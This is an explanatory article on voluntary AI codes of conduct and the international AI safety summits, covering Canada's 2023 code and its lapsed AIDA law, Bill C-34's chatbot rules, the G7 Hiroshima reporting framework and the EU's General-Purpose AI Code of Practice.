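# Voluntary AI codes of conduct and the international AI safety summits

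## Why governments turned to voluntary codes and summits in 2023

A voluntary code of conduct for artificial intelligence (AI) is a published set of measures that a company may choose to sign. A company that refuses to sign, breaks the code or leaves it faces no legal penalty. The United States, Canada and the G7, a group of seven large democracies, each obtained or published such promises in the second half of 2023. In November 2023 the United Kingdom held the first of a series of international AI summits, at Bletchley Park. The summits are not legally binding either. Governments chose these instruments when a new kind of AI product had spread quickly among the public and the main laws on AI were still in draft.

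### General-purpose and frontier models

An AI model is a program that developers create by training it on data instead of writing its rules by hand. Many models do a single job. AlphaGo plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines general-purpose AI as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks in different contexts. One such model can translate a letter, write software and summarise a contract, and other firms can adapt it to a particular trade.

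Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for the Bletchley summit, defined them by comparison with the best models then in existence, and gave as examples the models behind the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Bard. Such a definition changes as the technology advances, and so does the scope of any promise that depends on it. The commitments that seven companies made to the White House in July 2023 covered models more powerful than any then on the market, and listed GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the models they had to exceed. Eight more companies joined in September. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the White House then changed the comparison to the signing company's own most advanced model.

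Much of the trouble these models gave lawmakers came from how developers build them. The British paper describes two phases. In pre-training, the model practises predicting the next word in millions or billions of text documents, and the developer's software adjusts it to correct its errors. The model gains most of its core abilities in this phase, which also uses most of the computing power. In fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on smaller, carefully chosen datasets to suit it to particular tasks or steer its behaviour. In 2023 the whole process cost tens of millions of pounds for the most capable models. Only a few well-funded organisations could afford that, while a larger number of small firms built products using those organisations' models.

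One company's model could end up in thousands of products made by others, and the developer did not know in advance everything the model could do. The UK government paper reports that researchers and users frequently found abilities that testing before release had missed.

### Draft laws built around uses

In April 2021 the European Commission, the executive of the European Union (EU), proposed the AI Act, a law that sorted AI systems by their use. Software that screens job applicants or helps decide welfare claims counted as high-risk and came with strict duties. Chatbots and deepfakes counted as limited risk, with light transparency duties. The strict duties did not apply to spam filters.

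This scheme works well enough when a product has one use, but a general-purpose model has no single use to classify. The same model can sit behind a chatbot and a recruitment tool, and nobody can judge its dangers by looking at only one of those products. OpenAI, an American company, released ChatGPT in November 2022. The Berkman Klein Center's *EU AI Act* (2023), a Harvard explainer, describes a "significant hole" in the Commission's draft that became clear after the release. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) write in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* that the popularity of ChatGPT and similar systems surprised EU legislators.

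Some people had noticed this gap much earlier. Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, recalls that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, warned of it in a public consultation in August 2021, as did others. In November 2021 Slovenia, which then chaired the meetings of EU member governments, suggested that general-purpose AI might need separate treatment. By late 2022 the member governments had agreed that providers of such systems should have some obligations. Uuk works for the institute and so has a stake in this account, but the dates support it, because more than twenty governments would not have negotiated a common position in the few weeks after ChatGPT's release. ChatGPT added political urgency. The European Parliament included graded rules for these models in its negotiating position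 in June 2023, and the negotiators settled the final text that December.

Even after a law is agreed, it can take years to apply. On 31 May 2023 Margrethe Vestager, a vice-president of the Commission, said that the EU's rules would take effect in two to three years "in the best possible case", while the technology was developing "by the month". Newsday's *US, Europe working on voluntary AI code of conduct as calls grow* (2023) reported her remarks and said that the EU and the United States were drafting a voluntary code to cover the interval. The day before she spoke, hundreds of experts, including Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had signed a statement that AI could lead to human extinction and that reducing the risk should be a global priority. Vestager's estimate was about right. According to Uuk, the duties on general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, a little over two years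 after she spoke, with the Commission's power to enforce them following a year later.

Canada had a similar problem. Its government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT, as part of a larger bill. AIDA concentrated on "high-impact" systems, those with the greatest effect on health, safety and human rights. In April 2023 the bill passed its second reading, the vote on its general principle, and went to committee. Officials consulted on a voluntary code that summer, and the responsible minister announced it on 27 September. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2024), an internal briefing for the minister, traces the code directly to the launch of ChatGPT and the international concern that followed. The Government of Canada's announcement, *Minister Champagne launches voluntary code of conduct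 relating to advanced generative AI* (2023), calls the code a "critical bridge" to the time when AIDA would come into force. AIDA never came into force because the bill died when Parliament was prorogued ahead of the 2025 election, according to MLT Aikins' *The legal landscape of generative AI in Canada*.

Congress was not close to passing a comprehensive AI law of this kind, so President Biden's administration sought voluntary commitments from AI companies instead. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), a fact sheet published on 21 July, announced commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It also said that the administration was preparing an executive order and would pursue bipartisan legislation. The companies said they intended to keep their commitments until regulations on the same issues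 came into force.

Officials in Brussels, Ottawa and Washington presented voluntary codes as a temporary measure until legislation was ready. The case for acting before then rested on what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". AI systems gain abilities quickly, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Governments may lock in ineffective measures if they act too early, or leave the public exposed to serious harm if they wait for proof. A code looked attractive on both counts because ministers could publish one within months and replace it later without repealing a statute.

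### Why the effort became international

Companies sell the same model in many countries, and the UK government paper argued that the risks also cross national borders. The governments that wrote codes in 2023 therefore tried from the start to make them match. Inside Privacy's *EU and US Lawmakers Agree to Draft AI Code of Conduct* (2023) reports that Vestager planned to present the draft code to G7 leaders as a joint European and American proposal. The White House had consulted twenty other governments on its commitments, including Canada, India, Japan and Nigeria. It said it wanted the commitments to support Japan's work on AI principles in the G7, known as the Hiroshima process, and the summit Britain had announced in June.

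The UK government's introduction for participants, *AI Safety Summit*, limited the meeting to frontier AI and some narrow systems with dangerous capabilities. It proposed bringing together a small number of countries with academics, companies and civil society representatives who had already worked on the problem.

### Four terms, with examples from outside AI

A *voluntary code* binds only those who sign it, and only by their word. Canada, for example, has no specific federal law on the accuracy of scanned prices, according to the Competition Bureau's *Scanner price accuracy*, although some overcharges may break competition law. Many retailers have joined the Retail Council of Canada's voluntary code, but those that have not are not bound by it. Under the code, if an item without a price tag scans at more than the displayed price, the customer gets it free when it is worth less than $10,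 and gets $10 off when it is worth more.

*Binding regulation* consists of legal rules that apply whether or not a company agrees to them, and an authority can impose penalties for breaking them. Quebec handles the same pricing errors this way. The province's consumer protection agency, the Office de la protection du consommateur, says that shops that put prices on the shelf instead of on each item must apply a price accuracy policy when the till gets the price wrong. Éducaloi's *Price labelling and accuracy* advises that customers can complain to the agency if a shop ignores the rules.

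Voluntary codes work best where the potential harm is small, such as a wrong price on a box of noodles. A leaflet from Industry Canada (1998) described them as a cheap and flexible supplement to regulation, and sometimes a substitute for it. It warned that codes on their own may be insufficient when breaking them has serious consequences, such as risks to health, safety or the environment. It also noted that a company that breaks a code can incur liability under other laws.

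A *declaration* is a joint statement of governments' views and intentions that creates no legal duty. The best-known example is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *What is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights?* explains that it is not a treaty and does not directly create legal obligations for countries. A convention binds the governments that ratify it. Provisions of a declaration can still become binding over time. The UN Library Geneva's glossary notes that most provisions of the Universal Declaration now have the character of customary international law, meaning rules that became binding because states consistently followed them.

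A *summit* is a meeting of heads of government or ministers, sometimes with guests from outside government. The leaders of the G7 hold one every year. Participants can agree on a common text and announce plans, but a summit cannot pass laws, levy fines or give orders to companies. Leaders have to do those things through their national governments.

These definitions leave open two factual questions: what a promise changes when breaking it carries no penalty, and what a meeting changes when it has no powers. A company could keep its promise under a code by doing only what it had already planned, in which case the code would have changed nothing. A meeting can have an effect only through what the participants do afterwards, and some of them might have done the same without meeting. Both questions still applied in February 2026, when Bengio and colleagues found that most initiatives for managing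 the risks of AI were voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some practices into legal requirements.

### Timeline

*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the UN telecommunications agency, treats the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris summits as one series. India's summit came next, and PTI's *Switzerland to Host 2027 Global AI Summit in Geneva* (2026) lists it for 16 to 20 February 2026. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) counts the Geneva meeting as the fifth. The White House also returned to voluntary promises in 2026, under President Trump. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported the signing of an accord in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, and Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* gives its formal name, the Joint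 Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 July 2023 | Seven AI companies make voluntary commitments to the White House |
| 27 September 2023 | Canada publishes its voluntary code for advanced generative AI |
| October 2023 | The G7 publishes the Hiroshima code of conduct for AI developers |
| 1–2 November 2023 | The United Kingdom hosts the first summit, at Bletchley Park |
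| 21–22 May 2024 | Summit in Seoul, South Korea |
| 10–11 February 2025 | Summit in Paris, France |
| February 2026 | Summit in New Delhi, India |
| 29 September 2026 | President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies sign the White House accord |
| 21–22 June 2027 | Planned summit in Geneva, Switzerland |

Swissinfo (2026) reported that the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, used a visit to New Delhi to confirm Switzerland's offer to host the 2027 summit in Geneva, and that he named the United Arab Emirates as host for 2028.

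## Canada's voluntary code: what it asks and what became of the law behind it

Canada's voluntary code for advanced generative AI took effect on 27 September 2023, the day the industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, announced it. His department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), drew it up with companies and other interested groups. The code covers AI systems that generate text, images, sound or software code, but only if they have general-purpose capabilities. ISED's *Frequently asked questions for the Voluntary Code of Conduct* lists ChatGPT, Midjourney, Bard and Llama as examples. A tool that does one low-risk job, such as correcting grammar, is out of scope.

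### Six outcomes and eighteen measures

Signatories to ISED's *Voluntary Code of Conduct on the Responsible Development and Management* (2023) commit to working towards six outcomes. Accountability means that organisations understand their role, manage their risks and share information to avoid gaps between firms. Safety means that they assess risks and put safeguards in place before deployment. For fairness and equity, they consider the possible effects at each phase of development and use. Transparency means that they publish enough for consumers to make informed decisions and for experts to judge whether they have dealt with the risks. Human oversight and monitoring means that they watch how people use a system after release and update it as problems appear. Validity and robustness means that a system works as intended and resists cyber attacks, and that its makers understand how it behaves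 across the tasks it is likely to be used for.

The code then divides eighteen specific measures between developers and managers. Developers choose the methods, collect and process the data, and build and test the model. Managers put the system into operation, control its settings and access, and monitor it. One organisation can do both jobs. The code adds measures for systems that the public can use, because more people can misuse them in more ways.

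| Outcome | Measure | Developers | Managers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Risk management framework, with staff training | Yes | Yes |
| | Share information and best practices with other firms | Yes | Yes |
| | Several lines of defence, including outside audits before release | Public systems only | No |
| Safety | Assess foreseeable harms, including malicious use | Yes | Yes |
| | Proportionate safeguards | Yes | No |
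| | Guidance for firms that build on or run the system | Yes | No |
| Fairness and equity | Assess and curate training data | Yes | No |
| | Test for biased output before release | Yes | No |
| Transparency | Publish capabilities and limitations | Public systems only | No |
| | Free method of detecting the system's output, such as a watermark | Public systems only | No |
| | Describe the types of training data | Public systems only | No |
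| | Label systems that people could mistake for humans | No | Yes |
| Human oversight and monitoring | Monitor for harmful uses after release | No | Yes |
| | Keep a database of reported incidents | Yes | No |
| Validity and robustness | Test across many tasks before deployment | Yes | No |
| | Red-teaming: deliberate attacks to find weaknesses | Yes | No |
| | Assess and reduce cyber-security risks | Yes | Public systems only |
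| | Measure performance against recognised standards | Yes | No |

A company that runs a public system built by somebody else takes on six of these measures. A company that builds a system takes on sixteen, or twelve if the system is not open to the public. Signatories also make broader promises with no measures attached, such as helping to develop standards and prioritising human rights, accessibility and environmental sustainability.

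### How much the wording leaves open

The audit measure reads: "Employ multiple lines of defence, including conducting third-party audits prior to release." The code does not specify what standard an auditor should check against, how much access the auditor needs, or who should receive the result. A developer would still have conducted a third-party audit if it paid a consultant to read its documents for a week, kept the report private and released the model regardless of what the report concluded.

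Developers also promise to "implement proportionate measures to mitigate risks of harm". The developer decides what is proportionate, and nobody else has the authority to overrule it. Two companies with equally capable models could choose different measures in good faith. One might train its model to refuse questions about making a poison, while the other might only forbid such questions in its terms of use.

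The promise to publish a description of the types of training data is easier for outsiders to check, since they can see whether a description exists. But because it covers only "types" of data, a developer could arguably keep it with one sentence saying that it used public web pages, licensed books and computer code, without naming any dataset.

The code sets no deadline for adopting the measures, does not require signatories to report to the government, and has no procedure for removing a signatory that falls short. It also does not change existing law, so a company that mishandles personal information is answerable under federal privacy law whether or not it has signed.

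### A worked example: a fine-tuned public chatbot

Suppose a Canadian firm fine-tunes another company's large language model on its own customer conversations and sells the result to the public as a general-purpose assistant. The firm is clearly a manager, because it operates the assistant and controls access to it. It is less clear whether it is also a developer. The code's definition of development includes collecting and processing datasets, building models and testing them, and fine-tuning involves most of that work. The firm takes on all eighteen measures if fine-tuning counts as development, but only six if the sole developer is the company that trained the original model. The code does not specify how much a firm must change a model to become a developer, so the firm decides for itself.

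The broader reading fits the text better, but the firm could not carry out every measure alone. It can test its chatbot for bias, attack it to find weaknesses and clean up the conversations it collected, but it depends on the original developer to curate the pre-training text or describe it with any confidence. If that developer has signed the code, it has committed to giving firms like this one guidance on appropriate use, including what it has done about risks, and has its own twelve or sixteen measures to meet. If it has not signed, it has promised none of this under the code, and the firm must negotiate for the information in its contract or rely on what is public.

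Suppose the chatbot gives a user wrong health advice, an example from ISED's answers to common questions. The firm should notice through its monitoring and adjust its safeguards if it can. If the fault is in the underlying model, the firm reports the incident to the original developer, which logs it and updates the model where necessary. The code does not ask either company to tell the government or the public.

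A customer could confirm only four of the eighteen measures. They could check whether the chatbot identifies itself as AI, and whether the website has a statement of its limits, a description of the training data and a tool for detecting its output. An outside researcher could attack the chatbot to learn how robust it is, but could not tell whether the firm had done the same before release. The public cannot see the risk framework, the audit, the bias tests or the incident database unless the firm publishes them.

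### Who signed, and who did not

A copy of the official page printed on 2 November 2023, five weeks after the launch, lists 14 signatories, including the Toronto language-model developer Cohere, the software company OpenText, BlackBerry, and the research institutes Mila and Amii. The ministerial briefing of November 2024 gives the number as "more than 30". AI Governance Tracker's *Voluntary Code of Conduct on the Responsible Development and Management*, an unofficial database entry, lists 51 signatories in March 2025. The official list, on the current version of the code's page by ISED (2023), had 46 names in June 2026 and is the safer source to use. It has no joining dates, so the difference could come from a miscount or from organisations that left.

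OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon, xAI and Midjourney have not signed Canada's code, although Canadians use their products every day. The government gave four examples of systems the code should cover, and none of the companies behind them has signed. The first six companies named above had made commitments to the White House two months before Canada's code appeared, and several have since signed the EU's code of practice.

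Some signatories, including Cohere and IBM, train their own general-purpose language models. Many others are better described as users of AI, such as the bank CIBC, the telephone company TELUS, Mastercard, a charity for blind people (CNIB), a homework-help service (Alloprof) and the body that regulates real estate brokers in Quebec. A bank that runs a chatbot on another company's model has to meet only the five or six measures for managers, which include neither the outside audit nor the description of training data. The total of 46 signatories therefore overstates how far the code reaches into the development of advanced AI.

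### The objections of 2023

Champagne launched the code with endorsements from organisations that had signed it. In the Government of Canada's announcement, Benjamin Bergen, president of the Council of Canadian Innovators, a business lobby group, called it "a meaningful step in the right direction". Tobias Lütke, chief executive of the Canadian e-commerce company Shopify, wrote on X that he would not support the code, and that Canada needed more builders, not more referees, and should let other countries regulate. Shopify has not signed the code.

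Lütke's complaint is a weak objection to the code, because nobody had to sign it. It is more persuasive against the law that was supposed to follow.

Civil society critics thought the government had asked too little in the code and prepared it too quickly. They also objected that the code had no means of enforcement. The consultation lasted about six weeks, from early August to mid-September 2023, and overlapped with the end of the summer holidays. The government released the code within about two weeks of the consultation closing. It had held roundtables and received submissions from 92 respondents, including businesses, academics, civil society organisations and members of its own advisory council on AI. When it launched the code, it had not yet published its summary of the feedback, which it promised "in the coming days". A critic could fairly ask how much the responses had influenced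 a code released so soon after they arrived.

Champagne answered those worried about regulation by arguing that public trust would speed up the adoption of AI. An article on the legal commentary site Mondaq quotes an earlier assurance, from March 2023, that the planned law was meant "not to entrap good faith actors or to chill innovation". The government could answer those who wanted enforcement by pointing to that law. Its regulations on general-purpose systems would cover similar issues to the code, and the public would have another chance to comment on them. This second answer was reasonable while the bill was before Parliament, but it depended on the bill passing.

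### The law that was supposed to follow

AIDA was the third part of Bill C-27, which also contained a rewrite of Canada's privacy law for businesses. The original version required companies to work out whether their AI system was "high-impact", a term that later regulations would define. If it was, they had to identify and reduce the risks of harm and biased output, monitor whether their safeguards worked, keep records and publish a plain-language description of the system. If the system caused material harm, or was likely to, they had to notify the minister. The minister could order an audit, or order a company to stop using a system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm.

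A company that broke these duties faced a fine of up to C$10 million or 3% of its global revenue, whichever was greater. The bill also created more serious offences, such as releasing a system knowing it was likely to cause serious harm, if harm followed. Those carried fines of up to C$25 million or 5% of global revenue, and individuals could go to prison.

The code and the bill covered similar subjects but differed in who would check compliance. A company that had a serious incident would report it to the system's developer under the code and to the minister under AIDA. The code left audits to developers, while AIDA would have let the minister demand one. The bill's 2022 text had no separate provisions for general-purpose models. In November 2023 Champagne sent the committee studying the bill amendments that would have added duties for these models and listed the classes of high-impact system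 in the act itself.

The committee never finished its work. On 6 January 2025 Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign and that the governor general had prorogued Parliament at his request. Bill C-27 lapsed, because prorogation ends a session and, with it, any government bills that have not passed.

ISED left the code's eighteen measures unchanged but edited the page that presents them. The 2023 version described measures for firms to apply "in advance of binding regulation pursuant to the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act", words that the current version omits. The department's answers to common questions still describe AIDA as a bill before Parliament and the code as an interim measure until it takes effect. The temporary code had become open-ended without any new decision about whether it suited that role. The OECD (2026) still described it as a voluntary commitment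 in a policy database entry updated that July.

### Tumbler Ridge and Bill C-34

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, killed eight people and then herself. OpenAI had banned a ChatGPT account belonging to her in June 2025. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president for global policy, wrote to Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, that an automated system had flagged the account and staff had then reviewed it and banned it for breaking the company's usage policy. They did not tell the police because they saw no "credible and imminent planning", the company's threshold for doing so. After police released the shooter's name, OpenAI discovered that she had also used a second account.

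In the letter, OpenAI made new voluntary promises to set up direct contacts with Canadian police, improve its detection of banned users who return, and refer people in distress to local helplines. It had already loosened its criteria for contacting the police, and O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria it would have reported the account. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later apologised to the town. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", according to the German broadcaster DW.

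OpenAI had never signed Canada's code, but signing probably wouldn't have made a difference. Under the monitoring measure, a system's manager watches for harmful uses and then informs the developer or restricts use of the system. OpenAI was both manager and developer, and it had monitored for harmful uses and banned the account. None of the eighteen measures concerns telling the police about a user who may be dangerous.

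Four months after the shooting, on 10 June 2026, Marc Miller, the minister of Canadian identity and culture, introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act. Its list of harmful content comes from a 2024 online harms bill that never passed, according to a guide by the law firm DLA Piper, *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026). The firm infers that the bill's rules on users in crisis are "almost certainly a direct response" to Tumbler Ridge, and Miller cited the town when he defended the bill before a parliamentary committee. The government's explanation of the bill, *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act*, also gives a more general reason, that voluntary action by digital services "has not kept pace" with online harms. That statement covers social media as well as AI and does not mention the 2023 code.

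Most of the bill concerns social media, but one division deals with chatbots. House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), the text as introduced, defines a chatbot service as a publicly accessible AI system that converses in a human-like way and is capable of simulating a sustained relationship with a user, such as a friendship. Its operator would have to do the following:

- take adequate measures against the chatbot communicating seven kinds of harmful content, including content that incites violence or induces a child to self-harm;
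- interrupt the conversation at once if a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to seriously harm someone, and direct the user to a crisis service where a human being is available;
- reduce the risk that the chatbot poses as a human or a licensed professional, manipulates users into an emotional attachment that isolates them, or encourages violence or suicide;
- submit a digital safety plan to a new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, and publish a version of it.

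The bill is less strict about when an operator must warn the police, the question that Tumbler Ridge raised most directly. The Commission would have to issue guidelines on when an operator should notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) that a user may be about to kill or seriously injure someone. Operators would also have to report to the Commission what criteria they apply and how many times they notified the police. The bill itself does not require them to notify the police, although later regulations on emergencies could. If the bill had been law in June 2025, OpenAI would have had official guidance to consult and would have had to disclose its criteria to the Commission, but it would still have decided for itself whether to notify the police.

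According to DLA Piper, the Commission could impose penalties of up to C$10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is greater, and courts could fine a company up to C$20 million or 5% for the most serious offences. A company that had exercised due diligence would have a defence. Much of the bill's wording is as loose as the code's. For social media services, the bill lists factors that the Commission must weigh when it decides whether measures are "adequate", such as their effectiveness and the size of the service. It has no such list for chatbots. The important change from the code is that a regulator would decide what "adequate" means, and companies would have to comply.

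### Where the bill stands

Bill C-34 is not yet law. In *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, Geist (2026) reports that MPs debated it for several days in October and sent it to the House of Commons heritage committee, which planned at least 16 hours of hearings from mid-November. *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (MediaPolicy.ca, 2026) reports that by 5 December one day of public testimony remained and the committee was due to consider amendments in the new year. The governing Liberals have a majority, so the bill is unlikely to be voted down.

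Parliament has argued mainly about the bill's ban on social media accounts for children under 16. The chatbot rules have attracted less dispute. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, who founded the group Artificial Intelligence Governance and Safety Canada, called the bill "an important first step" in The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’ but safety advocates say more work* (2026), and said its effectiveness would depend on the details.

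Many of those details would be set by regulations that do not exist yet, including how many users a chatbot needs before the duties apply and which purposes exempt a system. Geist, a critic of the bill, counts dozens of issues left to regulations. He quotes a Conservative MP who told the House that, by the government's estimates, the new regulator would need 12 to 18 months or more to start making rules. DLA Piper expects that it could take years for every provision to come into force. Until then, the position for chatbots remains much as it was in 2023.

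### What would become binding and what would stay voluntary

The bill would turn some of the code's subjects into legal duties for large chatbot services and leave others alone.

| Subject in the code | What Bill C-34 would require |
|---|---|
| Telling people that they are dealing with AI | Operators reduce the risk that a chatbot passes for a human |
| Risk assessment and safeguards | Required for the listed kinds of harmful content and behaviour |
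| Monitoring and incidents | Users can flag problems; operators report the numbers and their responses to the Commission |
| Publishing information about the system | A public safety plan on harms and safeguards, with no duty to describe training data |
| Detecting AI-generated content | Social media services label realistic synthetic content; no equivalent duty on the chatbot's operator |
| Outside audit before release | Nothing |
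| Bias testing, red-teaming, cyber-security, benchmarking | Nothing specific |

The firm in the earlier example, with its fine-tuned assistant, would count as an operator under the bill. It would have duties only if it had enough users or if the government designated its chatbot as a significant risk. The company that trained the underlying model would have no duties for that product, because the bill regulates chatbot operators and has no separate category for developers. It would have duties for any large chatbot it ran itself. The bill could therefore bind OpenAI, Google and others that never signed the code, but mainly for their products' responses to users. It mostly doesn't cover how they build and test models before release.

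The government took two other steps in 2026, neither of which binds companies. In June, Prime Minister Mark Carney's government announced an AI strategy, which sets out what it plans to do. Gowling WLG, a law firm, presents Bill C-34 as a key development in the regulatory groundwork that followed. In July, the government opened a consultation on AI transparency. Developers that describe their training data or pay for an outside audit before release do so voluntarily, and this would remain true if Bill C-34 passed as introduced.

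## Degrees of obligation: from a bare promise to a law

"Voluntary" and "binding" are better understood as two ends of a scale than as separate categories. Canada's code leaves every judgement to the companies that sign it, while Bill C-34 would give some of those judgements to a regulator. Other governments have tried arrangements in between. The G7's code has no penalties, but companies can report publicly on how they follow it. The EU has attached an optional code to a compulsory law. California lets large developers write their own safety promises and can fine those that break them.

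### Five tests

Five questions help to place an instrument on that scale.

1. May a company refuse? Shopify turned down Canada's code and lost nothing by it. A company can avoid a statute only by staying out of the market or the size class that the statute covers.
2. How exact is the duty? A company can argue for years about whether its safeguards were "proportionate", but not about whether it filed a report within 15 days. To score the companies that had made promises to the White House in 2023, Wang and colleagues first had to turn eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, because the original wording gave no way of deciding whether a company had done enough.
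3. Who checks? It may be nobody, the public, a hired auditor, or an authority that can demand documents.
4. What follows a breach? The company may suffer nothing at all, some bad publicity, the loss of a legal advantage, a fine, or an order to withdraw its product.
5. Can a signatory leave? If it can leave on any day it likes, it can leave the day before it would have broken its word.

Scholars of international relations faced the same problem with treaties, some of which are legally binding but too vague to break. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) separates three properties of rules. Obligation is the extent to which a rule legally binds the parties, so that others can judge their behaviour under the law. Precision is how unambiguously the rule defines what it requires, allows or forbids. Delegation is how much authority the parties give outsiders to interpret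 and apply the rule, settle disputes or make further rules.

Each property is a matter of degree and can vary separately. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, is binding and precise but delegates little authority. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, is imprecise, but courts have the authority to decide what it means. The G7 is in the bottom row of the paper's table, low on all three properties, alongside spheres of influence and the balance of power.

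The questions about refusing and leaving measure obligation, the one about exactness measures precision, and the one about checking measures delegation. Penalties depend on both obligation and delegation, because a fine requires a legal duty and someone with the authority to impose it.

A harder rule is not necessarily more demanding. Abbott and colleagues point out that a declaration with no legal force can have the same content as a treaty. They left compliance out of their definition so that researchers could investigate whether harder rules are better obeyed, and they did not assume that harder law is superior. Instruments can also move along the scale. Governments agreed a binding but mostly general convention on the ozone layer in 1985 and added the precise Montreal Protocol two years later. Canada's ministers expected their code to develop in a similar way.

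### The Hiroshima code: a promise with public reports

The G7's Hiroshima code of October 2023 lists eleven actions for organisations that develop advanced AI, such as testing for risks before release and sharing information about incidents. A company can ignore the code without consequence. For its first fifteen months, the code also had no system for finding out who followed it.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, filled part of that gap in February 2025 with its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, which turns the eleven actions into structured questions about how an organisation manages risk. Answering is voluntary, and the OECD publishes each organisation's answers in full under its name. The first batch, published that April, covered 19 companies, according to *Reporting Framework* from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, and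 the total reached 25 reports by the end of the year.

The organisations that reported in 2025 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, a preparatory school in South Korea and nine Japanese firms, among them Fujitsu, NEC and SoftBank. Meta, xAI and Mistral AI, the leading French developer, did not report.

Zawya's *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025) carried the OECD's summary of that first round. Many organisations described increasingly sophisticated ways of evaluating risk, including red-teaming (adversarial testing). Large technology firms tended to describe the most advanced practices. Few other organisations used technical tools such as watermarks to mark AI-generated content.

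These findings cover what companies wrote, which may differ from what they did. The OECD warns that it does not review or verify the reports and that taking part does not certify compliance with the code. The companies that volunteered are also likely to be the ones with the most to report. The reports still have some value as evidence because they put a company's claims on record, so a journalist or former employee can compare them with its behaviour.

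In May 2026 the OECD (2026) launched a second version of the questions, with separate sets for companies that develop models, build applications or use them. More than 50 organisations pledged to complete it, and the OECD encouraged them to do so by 1 September to be included in its next analysis. By the end of November it had published 35 reports from that year, only about 20 of them from organisations on the pledge list. Mistral AI and SoftBank had pledged, but no report from either had been published. They may still report, since the OECD accepts submissions at any time, but nobody can make them. The newer participants also include many firms that mainly use AI, such as RATP, which runs the Paris metro. Canada's list of signatories has the same mixture.

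The reporting framework improves the result on only one of the five tests, who checks, and only slightly. The public can read the reports but has no right to see the records behind them.

### The EU code: optional, but attached to a law

The EU's AI Act, unlike the Hiroshima code, imposes duties on any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market. The company must keep technical documentation, give firms that build on the model the information they need, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. Some open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. Companies whose models pose "systemic risk", the Act's term for risks from the most capable models, must also evaluate them, including through adversarial testing. They must reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents without undue delay and maintain adequate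 cybersecurity. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out what a good evaluation looks like and how hard testers should try to break a model, which the Act does not specify. Thirteen independent experts drew it up, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models. Its signatories write a safety framework and give the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, a report on each model's risks and tests by the time the model goes on the market.

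A company may decline to sign the code, but it still has to obey the Act. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that companies that don't sign must demonstrate compliance by other means, and that signatories benefit from "increased trust". Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less regulatory scrutiny and smaller fines. This makes it a code backed by law, meaning that signing is voluntary but signing or breaking the code changes a company's position under a statute.

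Some 26 companies were among the first to sign the European Commission's AI code, Euronews reported in August 2025 (*Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*). By September 2026 the Commission listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The drop could reflect withdrawals, mergers or corrections. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show in some other way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. None of the large Chinese developers is on the list.

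Meta refused to sign, and Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. According to Bertuzzi, the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Meta's refusal is good evidence against that charge, since Meta is one of the largest American developers and could still offer its models in Europe. But a company that refuses gives up a known way of satisfying the regulator, so its choice is less free than Shopify's was in Canada.

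### How the Commission has used its powers

Soares (2026) explains in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the Commission could not enforce the duties on general-purpose models in their first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, obtain access to a model and evaluate it, order a company to reduce risks, and restrict or withdraw a model. The law firm Sorainen notes that the Commission adopted detailed procedural rules for these evaluations on 20 July.

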